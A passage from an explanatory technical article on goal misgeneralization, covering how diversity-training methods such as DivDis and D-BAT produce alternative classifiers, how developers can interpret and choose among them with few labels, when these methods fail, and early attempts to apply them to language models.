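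*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses regret in a different setting. It assumes a reliable reward for the true goal in levels where the goals conflict, and leaves ambiguity about the goal in those levels to future work.

Averaging two reward functions fails if they are exact opposites, because every action then has an average reward of zero. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with conflicting preferences about odd and even numbers, and trains a language model on a distribution of reward functions instead. In a test with four preferences about answer length, the model was as accurate as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and could produce answers of every preferred length. This variety helps a user who can ask for several answers and pick one, but a robot choosing between routes can take only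 one.

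## How can one tell what each model has learned, and choose among them?

A developer who can deploy only one model has to choose among trained heads, which are sets of parameters without descriptions. To find out which rule a head follows, researchers test it on inputs where features conflict, correlate its outputs with known features, or look at which parts of an image affect its output.

### Conflict tests

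For circles and squares, a conflict test uses the two combinations missing from training. The AND rule matches the shape on one and the background on the other. If a developer pools the results, the AND rule and a head that guesses at random both score 50%, so it is better to report each combination separately.

It is harder to build good conflicts from photographs. The best-known benchmark has 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear's shape with the texture of clocks. It scores a network by its shape bias, n_s / (n_s + n_t), where n_s and n_t count the answers that match the shape and the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found several problems with it:

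- People often couldn't recognize the textures. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.29.
- Some of the original shape remains visible in the textures. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that they also preserve color.
- The ratio hides how much a network uses either feature. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right.
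- The benchmark considers only a few candidate classes. Standard convolutional networks averaged 20% on shape and 30% on texture under this restriction, but 4% and 21% when all their classes counted. Applying the formula to these averages gives a shape bias of 40% in the first case and 16% in the second.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement with 6,000 cleaner images and separate scores for shape and texture. But even a well-made conflict test covers only the features its designer thought of. If every circle in the test has a thick border and every square a thin one, a head that classifies by border thickness will score as a shape classifier.

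### Correlation with known features

Correlating a head's outputs with a list of features takes less work, because it doesn't require specially made images. Lee and colleagues did this in the three-feature task where they compared DivDis with independently trained networks. The features must vary independently in the data used for the comparison, because on completely correlated training data every feature has a correlation of 1 with the output of a head that fits the labels.

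Correlations can also fail to show how a head combines features. On balanced circles and squares, the AND and OR rules each have a correlation of 0.58 with shape and 0.58 with background, although they disagree on both mixed combinations. Unlisted features are also a problem, as in a conflict test, because a head that follows one may correlate with a listed feature that often occurs alongside it.

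### Image regions

Developers don't need target labels to interpret the regions Grad-CAM highlights, and Lee and colleagues suggest checking these regions automatically with datasets that already mark where each object is. Grad-CAM distinguished the two MNIST-CIFAR heads, but that case was unusually easy because the researchers knew both features and each occupied its own half of the image. If Grad-CAM highlighted a circle, developers could not tell from that whether the head uses the circle's outline, color or border.

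In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the user doesn't know what the misleading feature is. They used four methods that compute each pixel's importance from gradients. These methods are related to Grad-CAM, which they did not test. They trained some networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and others to ignore all three. They then compared each importance map with an ideal map that highlighted only the misleading feature.

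The methods often highlighted the tag even when the network ignored it. On hand X-rays, the simplest gradient map had a similarity of 0.65 to the ideal map for a network that relied on the tag, and 0.56 for one that didn't. On dog photographs, the similarity was 0.71 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for one that didn't. None of the methods reliably showed when a network relied on the blur.

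The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. With no explanation, the median rating of a defective classifier was 4. With gradient maps, it was 3, even among people who had been warned about possible misleading features. The only group that clearly rejected the defective classifier, with a median rating of 2, had both a warning and a method that measures reliance on concepts the user names in advance.

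Examples on which the models disagree, as in the tank demonstration by Leask and colleagues, are more helpful when nobody has named the feature. But a person still has to guess the rule from a few pictures that may differ in several ways.

### Descriptions in words

Recent work uses language models to make such guesses. Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025), in *VERBA*, gave a language model a sample of inputs with the outputs of two classifiers and asked it to describe how the classifiers differ. To check the description, they asked a second language model to predict one classifier's outputs on new inputs, given the description and the other classifier's outputs.

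One test used pairs of decision trees that predict blood donation and disagree on 20% to 25% of inputs. With the best descriptions, the second language model was right on 70% of the inputs where the trees disagreed and 83% of those where they agreed. That is about 80% overall, no better than copying the first tree's answers. But copying would get every disagreement wrong, so the descriptions contained some information about where the trees differ. When the describing model also saw the structure of the trees, the figures rose to 75% and 94%. Doda and colleagues tested only small models on tables of data, where each column already has a name such as "age".

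For language models, researchers call this task model diffing. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected two models' responses to 1,000 real user prompts. They had a language model note the differences in each pair of responses, then grouped similar notes and summarized each group as a hypothesis. Another language model judged the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) also proposes differences using one set of prompts and tests them on another.

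Kempf and colleagues tried their method on models with known alterations. It correctly described a model trained on risky financial advice as giving harmful advice. The judge saw this difference in only 3.4% of test cases, but always in the altered model. The method failed on a model trained to assume that its user is female. The assumption never appeared explicitly in the responses, and few prompts were suitable for revealing it. Instead, the method reported real side effects of the training, such as shorter answers. The scores cover only the differences the method finds, so they don't measure how many it misses.

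Comparing the models' internals might reveal differences that don't show in their responses, but it can also suggest differences that aren't real. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that fine-tuning can change how a model represents a feature it already had, and that some methods then report this feature as new. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) presents a method for image models that visualizes the differences between two internal representations. This method could suit D-BAT's separate models better than DivDis heads, which share every layer except the last.

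A good description should also predict what happens when an input changes. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) edited prompts to find out what caused unexpected behavior in language models. AI agents with tools for reading a model's internal activations predicted the results of these edits no better than agents that only read the transcript.

### Choosing a head with a few labels

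A developer can also choose a head without describing it. DivDis does this by active querying, which means picking the most informative inputs for a person to label:

1. For each target input x, add up the differences between the heads' predictions, Σᵢ≠ⱼ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|.
2. Label the m inputs with the highest totals.
3. Keep the head that is most accurate on those labels.

The ranking works much like query by committee, but the developer uses the labels to choose a model rather than to train one. The developer could also keep all the heads and weight them by how well they fit the labels, as researchers have done with reward models.

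Because the procedure scores each input separately, the m inputs it picks may all be of one kind. If four heads followed the four rules for circles and squares, both mixed combinations would have the same total score. The procedure could then pick only circles on light backgrounds, and labeling them would leave the shape and OR rules tied. Labeling one input of each kind would avoid this.

Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with two other ways of using target labels, on completely correlated versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. One adds the labeled examples to the training set. The other trains a network normally, then refits its last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. DivDis with 4 labels had higher worst-group accuracy than either method with 128, though it also had the advantage of training on unlabeled target data.

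On MNIST-CIFAR, one label was enough to find the better head. Random querying, which labels randomly chosen target inputs, needed about 32. It wastes labels on inputs where the heads agree, but it lets a developer collect the labels before training the heads.

### How many labels are enough?

For random querying, Lee and colleagues prove that the best of N heads will be chosen with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of labels is

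m = 2 (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. With two heads, a gap of 25 percentage points and a 5% risk of choosing wrongly, this gives 141 labels. Twenty heads would need 214, so extra heads add little to the cost. The gap has a much larger effect, because halving it quadruples the number of labels. The formula doesn't apply to active querying, which deliberately picks unusual inputs.

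This helps explain why choosing among ordinary models can take far more labels. Ordinary classifiers can have very similar accuracy, whereas DivDis trains its heads to behave differently, and by the formula, a gap of 1 point takes 625 times as many labels as a gap of 25. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) reports that earlier methods often needed several hundred to several thousand labels. In tests on over 1,500 pretrained classifiers, the method in *All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) needed up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest earlier method.

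The chance of keeping the worse head is simpler to calculate for active querying with two heads and two classes. If the heads disagree on every queried input, exactly one is right each time, and the procedure keeps the one that is right more often. The table shows the chance of keeping the worse head if the errors are independent.

| Labels | Better head right 90% of the time | 75% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
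| 1 | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 16% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 10% | 32% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 1.7% | 21% |

The MNIST-CIFAR result is consistent with this table. If the heads disagreed on half the inputs and the better one was right on 75% of those, its overall accuracy would be 25 points higher than the other's, which is about the difference between the chosen head and a digit classifier. About 16 of the 32 random labels would then be informative, with around a 2% risk of choosing the wrong head. For one active label to be enough, the better head must have been right far more than 75% of the time on the inputs with the largest disagreement.

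The independence assumption can fail because the top-ranked inputs may resemble one another. A head that gets one wrong may then get them all wrong, in which case five labels provide little more information than one.

### When every head is wrong

The procedure always returns a head, even if none has learned the intended rule. In the collages experiment, no DivDis head learned to use the photograph much. If the photograph had been the intended feature, the procedure would still have picked one of them. It therefore needs a "none of these" outcome.

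When two heads disagree on an input with two possible classes, one of them always matches the label, so no single label can show that both use the wrong feature. The evidence has to come from their overall scores. If the heads use shape and background, but the intended feature is the border, which varies independently of both, each head will be right on about half the disputed inputs. With five labels, there is a 37.5% chance that one head gets at least four right, and it could easily be mistaken for a good classifier. With 16 labels, the chance that either head gets at least 12 right is about 8%, whereas a head with 90% accuracy would do so 98% of the time.

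A developer can account for this possibility by adding a hypothesis under which each disputed label is equally likely to favor either head. The table assumes that a correct head is right 90% of the time and that all three hypotheses are equally likely before labeling.

| Result of five labels | Leading head is correct | Other head is correct | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 95% | under 0.1% | 5% |
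| 4 to 1 | 68% | 0.1% | 32% |
| 3 to 2 | 19% | 2% | 79% |

A simple majority vote would accept the leading head in all three rows.

Labels on inputs where the heads agree provide more direct evidence. For example, both heads output 1 for a circle on a dark background with a thin border, but the border rule outputs 0. If the label is 0, it contradicts every hypothesis on the list. Active querying gives the lowest priority to inputs where the heads agree, so the developer has to set aside some labels for them. If both heads are wrong on 10% of these inputs, labeling 29 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one such case. A single case could also be an ordinary mistake or a wrong label, so the developer should compare the heads' error rate on these inputs with their error rate on familiar data.

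Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built a similar check into a robot arm that learns from people. In their example, a person pushes the arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but none of the robot's hypotheses involve distance to the table. The robot assumes that the probability of a human action u under hypothesis θ is proportional to

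exp( −β C_θ(u) )

where C_θ(u) is the cost of the action under that hypothesis. A high β means that people's actions fit the hypothesis closely, and β = 0 means they are random. Earlier methods usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with θ, so if β comes out low for every hypothesis, the robot can infer that its list is probably missing the right one.

They acknowledge that the robot can still mistake a missing hypothesis for noise. If a listed hypothesis explains a person's action fairly well, the robot may attribute the remaining difference to clumsiness. This becomes more likely as the list grows more flexible. They suggest collecting much more human input, and more varied kinds of it, until no single hypothesis can explain it all.

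## When do these methods miss the hypothesis that matters?

A developer can't choose the intended rule if none of the trained models has learned it. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied when this happens with DivDis and D-BAT in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. (OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) They assumed that someone could always pick the best model on the list, so their results measure coverage, not disambiguation.

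### The spurious ratio

The spurious ratio of a dataset is the share of inputs on which a proxy and the intended rule give the same answer:

r = share of inputs x with h(x) = h\*(x)

Here h is the proxy and h\* is the intended rule. In the circles and squares example, the proxy is the background, and the training data have a ratio of 1. Target data with all four combinations of shape and background in equal numbers have a ratio of 0.5, so the background carries no information about the shape. If the target data contain only circles on light backgrounds and squares on dark ones, the ratio is 0, and the background rule is always wrong. A dataset has a separate ratio for each proxy.

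Most of the results Lee and colleagues reported for DivDis come from target data with a ratio of 0.5. In Waterbirds-CC, for example, half of the target images show a bird on its usual background.

### Proposition 1

To compare the two losses with the same training order, Benoit and colleagues made a sequential version of DivDis that finishes training an ordinary model before training a second one to be independent of it.

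The analysis of both methods uses a version of the task with points in a square, where the training points lie only in the upper left and lower right quarters. Every model is a straight boundary through the center. The intended rule is the vertical boundary, and the proxy is the horizontal one. The two rules conflict everywhere in the other two quarters. The analysis assumes that ordinary training finds the proxy. The table shows the second model each method finds and its accuracy over the whole square.

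| Ratio on target data | D-BAT | Accuracy | Sequential DivDis | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Vertical boundary | 100% | Diagonal boundary | 75% |
| 0.5 | Horizontal boundary with labels reversed | 50% | Vertical boundary | 100% |

D-BAT trains a second model to contradict the first, which follows the proxy, on every target point. At a ratio of 0, the intended rule contradicts the proxy on all of these points and also fits the training data. At a ratio of 0.5, half the target points lie in the same quarters as the training points, and a model that contradicts the proxy there must also misclassify training points.

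Sequential DivDis tries to make the second model independent of the first, which here means disagreeing on half the target points. At a ratio of 0.5, the intended rule disagrees with the proxy on exactly half. At a ratio of 0, it disagrees on all of them, so the method prefers a diagonal that cuts both quarters in two. For ratios up to 0.5, the angle between its boundary and the horizontal is

90° − arctan( (1 − 2r) / (1 − r) )

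At a ratio of 0.25, the angle is about 56° and the accuracy is 83%.

The original version of DivDis, which trains both heads together, has no such proof. In experiments, it found both rules at a ratio of 0.5 but missed the intended rule at a ratio of 0. D-BAT and sequential DivDis showed the same pattern when small neural networks replaced the straight boundaries.

This explains the earlier dispute over mutual information, since *Agree to Disagree* tested the measure at a ratio of 0 and Lee and colleagues tested it at 0.5.

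The result for D-BAT at 0.5 depends on an extreme assumption. The proof takes both models to be completely certain, which makes the penalty infinite wherever they agree, so the second model gives up the training labels however small the weight α is. Real models are less certain. Suppose the first model in the circles and squares example is certain, and the second gives the correct label of a circle on a dark background a probability of q. With balanced target data, these circles contribute

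−½ ln q − (α/4) ln(1 − q)

to the second model's loss, which is lowest at q = 2/(2 + α). With α = 1, the second model gives the correct label a probability of 67% and keeps it. With α = 5, the probability is 29% and the model gets the training label wrong. Benoit and colleagues used α = 5 for D-BAT in their main image tests because they wanted to see what happens when a method fully optimizes disagreement.

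### Changing the ratio on images

On MNIST-CIFAR, the researchers controlled the ratio by changing how often zeros appeared with cars and ones with trucks in the target data. D-BAT did best at a ratio of 0, and both versions of DivDis did best at 0.5. At other ratios, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Pairing digits with clothing gave a similar pattern. As the ratio approached 1, all the methods fell to chance, which is unavoidable because the target data then contain no conflicts between the rules.

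Neither choosing the best α for each ratio nor training more models removed the pattern, so the large α explains only part of D-BAT's trouble with balanced data.

The effect was much smaller on CelebA portraits, with hair color as the intended feature and gender as a completely correlated proxy.

| Ratio on target data | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
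| 1 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method was still most accurate at the ratio that suits it, but its accuracy was less than two points lower at the other ratio. These are average accuracies, so accuracy in the worst group may have changed more. An unfavorable ratio doesn't always prevent success on artificial data either. In *Agree to Disagree*, D-BAT did well on digits and clothing with balanced target data.

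A developer normally doesn't know the ratio, because calculating it requires the intended labels. But if an ordinarily trained model has learned the proxy, its accuracy on the target data equals the ratio. Labeling 100 random target inputs would then be enough to estimate the ratio to within about ten percentage points. Benoit and colleagues suggest using this estimate to mix the two losses, or collecting target data with a ratio that suits the chosen method.

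The estimate could also help with ACE, Daniels and colleagues' method, which trains two heads to disagree on at least a minimum share of target inputs. With one proxy, the true share is 1 − r, so a developer who estimates a ratio of 0.7 could set the minimum as high as 30%.

Better substitutes for counting disagreements would not solve this problem. Marchant and colleagues designed their loss to maximize disagreement more faithfully, but at a ratio of 0.5 and a large α, maximum disagreement still means reversing the proxy. They also describe a 2025 loss by Mishra and Liu that gives less weight to disagreement where training and target data overlap, which is where D-BAT's two aims conflict. However, Mishra and Liu used their loss to estimate error, not to find alternative rules.

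### Proposition 2

Even with suitable target data, a list of very different models can leave out every useful one. Take four unlabeled inputs, A to D, whose correct labels are 1, 1, 0 and 0. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label them, and a flexible network can produce any of these while still fitting the training data perfectly. The table shows seven of the 16 labelings.

| Hypothesis | A | B | C | D | Correct labels |
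|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The list is very diverse, since any two of its seven hypotheses agree on at most two of the four inputs. Yet none of the seven gets more than two labels right, which is no better than guessing. Of the 16 possible labelings, the list misses all five that do better: the correct one and the four with a single mistake.

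Benoit and colleagues prove a general version using the Hadamard code from coding theory. For N unlabeled inputs, where N is a power of two, there can be 2N − 1 hypotheses that each agree with the truth, and with any other hypothesis, on at most half of the inputs. For example, 1,024 inputs allow 2,047 diverse but useless hypotheses.

Adding one more hypothesis would help only slightly. At most 2N labelings of N inputs can all differ from one another on at least half the inputs, so in a list of 2N such labelings, at least one must match the truth on more than half. With 1,024 inputs, that guarantees only 513 correct labels.

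Proposition 2 is a worst-case result. It shows that such a list exists, but not that gradient descent would ever produce it. DivDis and D-BAT usually train only two models, so their successes must come partly from the network's inductive bias, which makes most possible labelings unlikely.

Benoit and colleagues measured how consistently a network learns each labeling, which they call the agreement score. The labelings that DivDis and D-BAT found scored about as high as the true one and well above random labels. But a labeling that a network learns easily can still be wrong. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with a completely correlated proxy, the models that D-BAT and DivDis found were only 60.1% and 57.3% accurate. These networks had not been pretrained on another dataset.

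Pretraining made a large difference on Waterbirds. Using a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, rather than one trained from scratch, raised DivDis's worst-group accuracy from 28.9% to 81.3% and D-BAT's from 25.3% to 59.1%.

### Architecture and pretraining

The researchers then compared ten combinations of architecture and pretraining on Waterbirds-CC, and the table shows worst-group accuracy for six. ViT (vision transformer) is an architecture that divides an image into patches. MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO are ways to pretrain a network on ImageNet pictures without labels.

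| Network and pretraining | Ordinary training | D-BAT, second model | DivDis, better head |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet with labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ResNet50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ViT, ImageNet with labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| ViT, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| ViT, DINO | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% |

The gap between the best and second-best combination was about 10 points for D-BAT and 21 for DivDis. The best choice for both methods was a ResNet50 pretrained with ImageNet labels, which is also what the two original papers used. A developer who had started with a different network could have concluded that the methods don't work. (The 70.5% for DivDis is below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported, but Benoit and colleagues turned off its data augmentation and used another version of the images.)

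D-BAT's second model had a higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training in nine of the ten combinations, and the better DivDis head did in eight. But D-BAT exceeded the 50% expected from random guessing in three combinations and DivDis in one, so in most cases even the better model still relied heavily on the background.

Accuracy with ordinary training did little to predict these differences. Ordinary training did slightly better with the ViT pretrained on labels than with the matching ResNet50, but DivDis did 48 points worse with the ViT. Accuracy on ImageNet did not predict them either. The ViT with MAE pretraining was the most accurate on ImageNet after fine-tuning, but with either method it was well behind the best network on Waterbirds-CC.

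Office-Home, the dataset with 65 kinds of object, also showed gaps of 15 to 17 points between the best and second-best networks. But ordinary training had a gap of almost 15 points between its top two networks, so most of the gap probably comes from the quality of the pretrained features. With the best network, D-BAT raised accuracy from 75.9% to 79.2%, while DivDis lowered it to 70.7%.

### Training more models

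Benoit and colleagues found that increasing the number of hypotheses from two to five did little to improve the best model's score. They used the second-best network for each method and dataset. With DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, the best head scored 49.4% with two heads, 51.7% with three, 49.6% with four and 48.4% with five. With D-BAT, the second model scored 57.1% and the next three about 45%, so the extra models did not raise the best score. On Office-Home, the largest gain was 0.7 points.

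DivDis got worse with many more heads, up to 64. The researchers suspect the disagreement loss becomes hard to optimize with more than about eight heads because it averages over all pairs of heads. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so two identical heads barely change the average. They suggest penalizing the most similar pair instead, but did not test this.

These tests used datasets with one main proxy, where two models should be enough if the method works. More models did help when there were more features to find. On the four-picture collages, Lee and colleagues got better coverage from four heads than from two, and Teney and colleagues' gradient penalty kept improving as they added models, up to 96.

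### Swapping the target data

The best network can also depend on the target data. To show this for D-BAT, Benoit and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and used the groups as the true labels. They also used two artificial labelings of the same pictures. One was easy for an MLP (a network of fully connected layers) to learn, and the other was easy for a ResNet18 (a standard image network). The training set contained only pictures on which both artificial labelings matched the true one, which made them completely correlated proxies.

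The experiment used the same training data with two sets of target data. In the first set, the MLP's proxy had a ratio of 0 and the ResNet18's had a ratio of 0.5. In the second, these ratios were swapped.

| Target data | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP's proxy always wrong | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet18's proxy always wrong | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT's first model learns the proxy its architecture is biased toward, and the second model is trained to contradict the first on the target data. Contradicting the proxy everywhere gives the true label every time if the proxy is always wrong on that data, but only half the time if the proxy is right half the time.

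Benoit and colleagues built these datasets to produce a reversal, so its size isn't typical. When they replaced the MLP with a ViT, the ranking of the two networks reversed in the same way, but the gaps were smaller (76.4% against 58.1% with one set of target data, and 68.1% against 79.0% with the other). They expect DivDis to behave similarly but did not find a practical way to test it.

### Detecting the dataset

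All these tests assume that models disagree because they have learned different rules. But *Agree to Disagree* warns that a model may instead learn to tell training data from target data, if that is easier than using a new feature.

Suppose a different camera took the target pictures of circles and squares and left a date stamp in the corner of each. The second model could then apply the background rule to pictures without a stamp and reverse it for pictures with one. This stamp rule fits the training data perfectly and contradicts the first model on every target picture. With balanced target data and 90% confidence, D-BAT's average penalty is 0.198 for the stamp rule and 0.957 for the shape rule, so the loss strongly favors the stamp rule.

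DivDis does not reward a simple reversal. But a head could follow the background on pictures without a stamp and, on stamped ones, output 1 whenever the figure is left of center. If position is unrelated to background, the mutual information is zero, as it is for the shape rule. The loss is then the same for both rules, so the network's inductive bias determines which one the head learns.

Good results on a third kind of data are evidence against this shortcut. On colored MNIST, D-BAT still did well when the target data contained none of the digits in the test, which a model that had only learned to recognize the target set could not have done. On MNIST-CIFAR, however, accuracy dropped when the target photographs showed frogs and other new subjects. Either the shortcut or the difficulty of applying features learned from frogs to trucks could explain that drop.

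D-BAT also tests a version without a separate target set, which searches for small changes to training inputs that would make two models disagree. This worked for points in a square but failed for deep networks on images, because tiny changes unrelated to the features of interest can alter such a network's answer.

*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* proposes another version of disagreement training that needs no separate target set, which removes one dataset a model could learn to recognize. But if the proxy and the intended rule agree on every training input, training models to disagree on those inputs can't separate the two rules.

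Telling datasets apart is useful for some purposes. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) trains classifiers to fit the training data and disagree with an existing model on a new batch of inputs. If they can easily do both, the new inputs probably differ from the old ones. According to Marchant and colleagues, the weight on disagreement is about 1/N for N training examples, so contradicting the model on the entire batch counts only about as much as one training error. The classifiers therefore have little reason to give up correct training labels, but they can still use a date stamp to tell the new batch from the training data and disagree only there.

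### Learning from several environments

Another approach is to collect labeled data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and look for features whose relationship with the label stays the same. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the limits of this approach. The paper does not analyze DivDis or D-BAT, but its theory addresses a similar question about when data can reveal the intended feature.

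They measure diversity by γ, which describes how much the misleading features shift between environments. If γ is zero, it can be impossible to identify the intended features even with unlimited data. In one simplified model, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (Eγ²)

where d is the number of input dimensions, k the number of dimensions that contain the intended features, and E the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the requirement, while doubling their diversity cuts it to a quarter. A few very different hospitals can therefore be more informative than many similar ones.

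Even when there is enough data to identify the intended feature, finding it may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct problems that an exhaustive search can solve with a moderate number of examples, but only in exponential time. They prove that any fast algorithm for these problems would also solve another search problem, which they assume no fast algorithm can solve. The result depends on that assumption and concerns specially constructed cases.

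The formula also requires the environments to vary in every misleading direction. If hospitals use different scanners but all place the same ruler beside each lesion, γ can be large while the ruler remains a perfect proxy.

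## Do these methods work on large language models?

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model on past cases to decide refund claims. All the past claims were either small and polite, which staff approved, or large and rude, which staff rejected. A rule about size and a rule about politeness fit this data equally well, as with shape and background. If the model answers only "approve" or "reject", DivDis and D-BAT can treat it as a classifier, much as the DivDis researchers did when they tested sentences that contradict each other.

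Longer answers are harder to compare. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible answers of ten tokens. DivDis tabulates how often two models give each pair of classes, but no program can do that for so many answers. Comparing the models token by token is feasible, but it rewards differences in wording. "We've approved your refund" and "Your money is on its way" share almost no tokens but express the same decision. Policy-diversity objectives that compare meanings avoid this problem, but two answers can differ in meaning even when the models have the same goal.

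Pretraining also limits the alternatives, because it determines many of the features a model can easily use, and every copy fine-tuned from that model shares them. Pretraining several large models just to get different features would be extremely expensive, so researchers have worked with small models or varied only a small part of a large one.

### Blocking the features a network has already used

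Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, tried diverse training on a series of harder and harder tasks that ended with language modeling. The first method uses singular vectors. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, which is equal to a sum of simple parts:

W = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Here vᵢ is an input pattern that the layer responds to, uᵢ is the output it produces, and the singular value σᵢ is the strength of the response. A few singular values usually grow much larger than the rest during training. Yunis treats their vectors as the simple features that ordinary training prefers, and blocks them as follows:

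1. Train a network normally.
2. For each weight matrix, save the three input vectors with the largest singular values.
3. Start again from random weights and train on the same data, but remove any component along the saved vectors from the weights and from every update.
4. Save three more vectors for each matrix and repeat.

Step 3 replaces each gradient ∇W with ∇W(I − VVᵀ), where the columns of V are the saved vectors. This is a form of projected gradient descent and needs no target data.

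Yunis ran up to 50 rounds of this on MNIST-CIFAR with a small four-layer network. To see which half of the image each network used, Yunis replaced the digit with one from the other class and kept the label. In early rounds, this caused errors on nearly 100% of images, while replacing the photograph made no difference. In later rounds, the networks relied more on the photograph. Replacing it caused errors on at least 60% of images, while replacing the digit caused errors on fewer than half.

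Training error stayed near zero, but error on new, unaltered images rose over the rounds, so a Rashomon set based on held-out performance might exclude the later networks. A second test was less conclusive. Yunis trained a linear classifier to identify the photograph from the networks' middle layers. It was 65.1% accurate for early networks and 69.3% for later ones, but the uncertainty on the later figure, 3.9 points, is almost as large as the difference.

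### A similarity penalty for larger image models

The next experiments used ResNet18 networks trained on ten ImageNet classes. Yunis combined the features of ten networks and trained a linear classifier on the combined features to recognize CIFAR-100's 100 classes. This measures how much the features help with a new task.

| Networks | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
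| Ten networks with different random seeds | 29.8% |
| Ten networks from projected gradient descent | 30.4% |
| Ten networks with a similarity penalty | 35.7% |

Projected gradient descent was only 0.6 points better than changing the seed, and each figure has an uncertainty of 0.3 to 0.6 points. Yunis suspects that the networks relearned the same features in a different arrangement. If a feature moves to other hidden units, its new direction can be perpendicular to the old one, and the next layer can still use it.

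The similarity penalty doesn't depend on how the hidden units are arranged. It uses a measure called CKA. For each pair of examples i and j, let Kᵢⱼ be the similarity of one network's internal responses to them, and let Lᵢⱼ be the same for another network. After centering the responses,

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / ( ‖K‖ ‖L‖ )

which is 1 if both networks find the same examples similar. Each new network minimizes its usual loss plus a multiple of its CKA with a randomly chosen earlier network.

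The gain of almost six points over random seeds shows that the penalty produced more useful features, but not that it can separate completely correlated rules. Suppose one network's internal response records only the shape and another's records only the background. Their CKA is 0 over all four combinations of shape and background, but 1 on the two training combinations, where the features always coincide. Yunis computed the penalty on training data, so switching the background network to shape would not lower it. Real networks record many more details, so the penalty could still make them differ, but Yunis did not test it on MNIST-CIFAR.

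### Language modeling

Yunis trained groups of six small, eight-layer language models on BabiStories, a collection of simple stories, and tested each group's averaged predictions on Simple English Wikipedia. The score is next-token cross-entropy, so lower is better.

| How the models differ | Loss on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Random seeds only | 7.68 |
| Similarity penalty, five versions | 7.69 to 7.72 |
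| Reward for different token probabilities, three versions | 7.66 to 7.69 |
| More weight on tokens an earlier model got wrong, two versions | 7.65 to 7.66 |
| More weight on tokens an earlier model was unsure about, two versions | 7.65 |

The uncertainties range from 0.01 to 0.05, and Yunis reports no significant improvement over random seeds from any of these methods. Weighting the models by their confidence or their disagreement didn't help either. The thesis also gives two losses, 7.65 and 7.68, for what appears to be the same set of evenly weighted models, a gap as large as the biggest gain in the table.

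The similarity penalty made the models' internal responses less alike, but the gradients of their prediction loss stayed similar. Yunis takes this as a sign that the models changed their internal representations without changing what they predicted. In the image experiments, the penalty made the gradients less similar too. Yunis suggests this is because image classification leaves much of a network's capacity unused, whereas predicting text uses most of it.

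Rewarding different predictions also pushes a new model to disagree with the earlier one even where the earlier one was right. Giving more weight to difficult tokens avoids this, but some tokens are difficult because they are unpredictable. Yunis thinks we still need a general method for finding parts of the data that lead to different solutions, so that one doesn't have to be designed for each problem.

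These results are weak evidence about large models. If the losses are in nats, as is usual, a loss of 7.68 means the models were about as uncertain as if choosing among 2,200 equally likely tokens. The score also measures the average of six models, so it could miss a single model that had learned a different and useful rule.

### Reward models that share their errors

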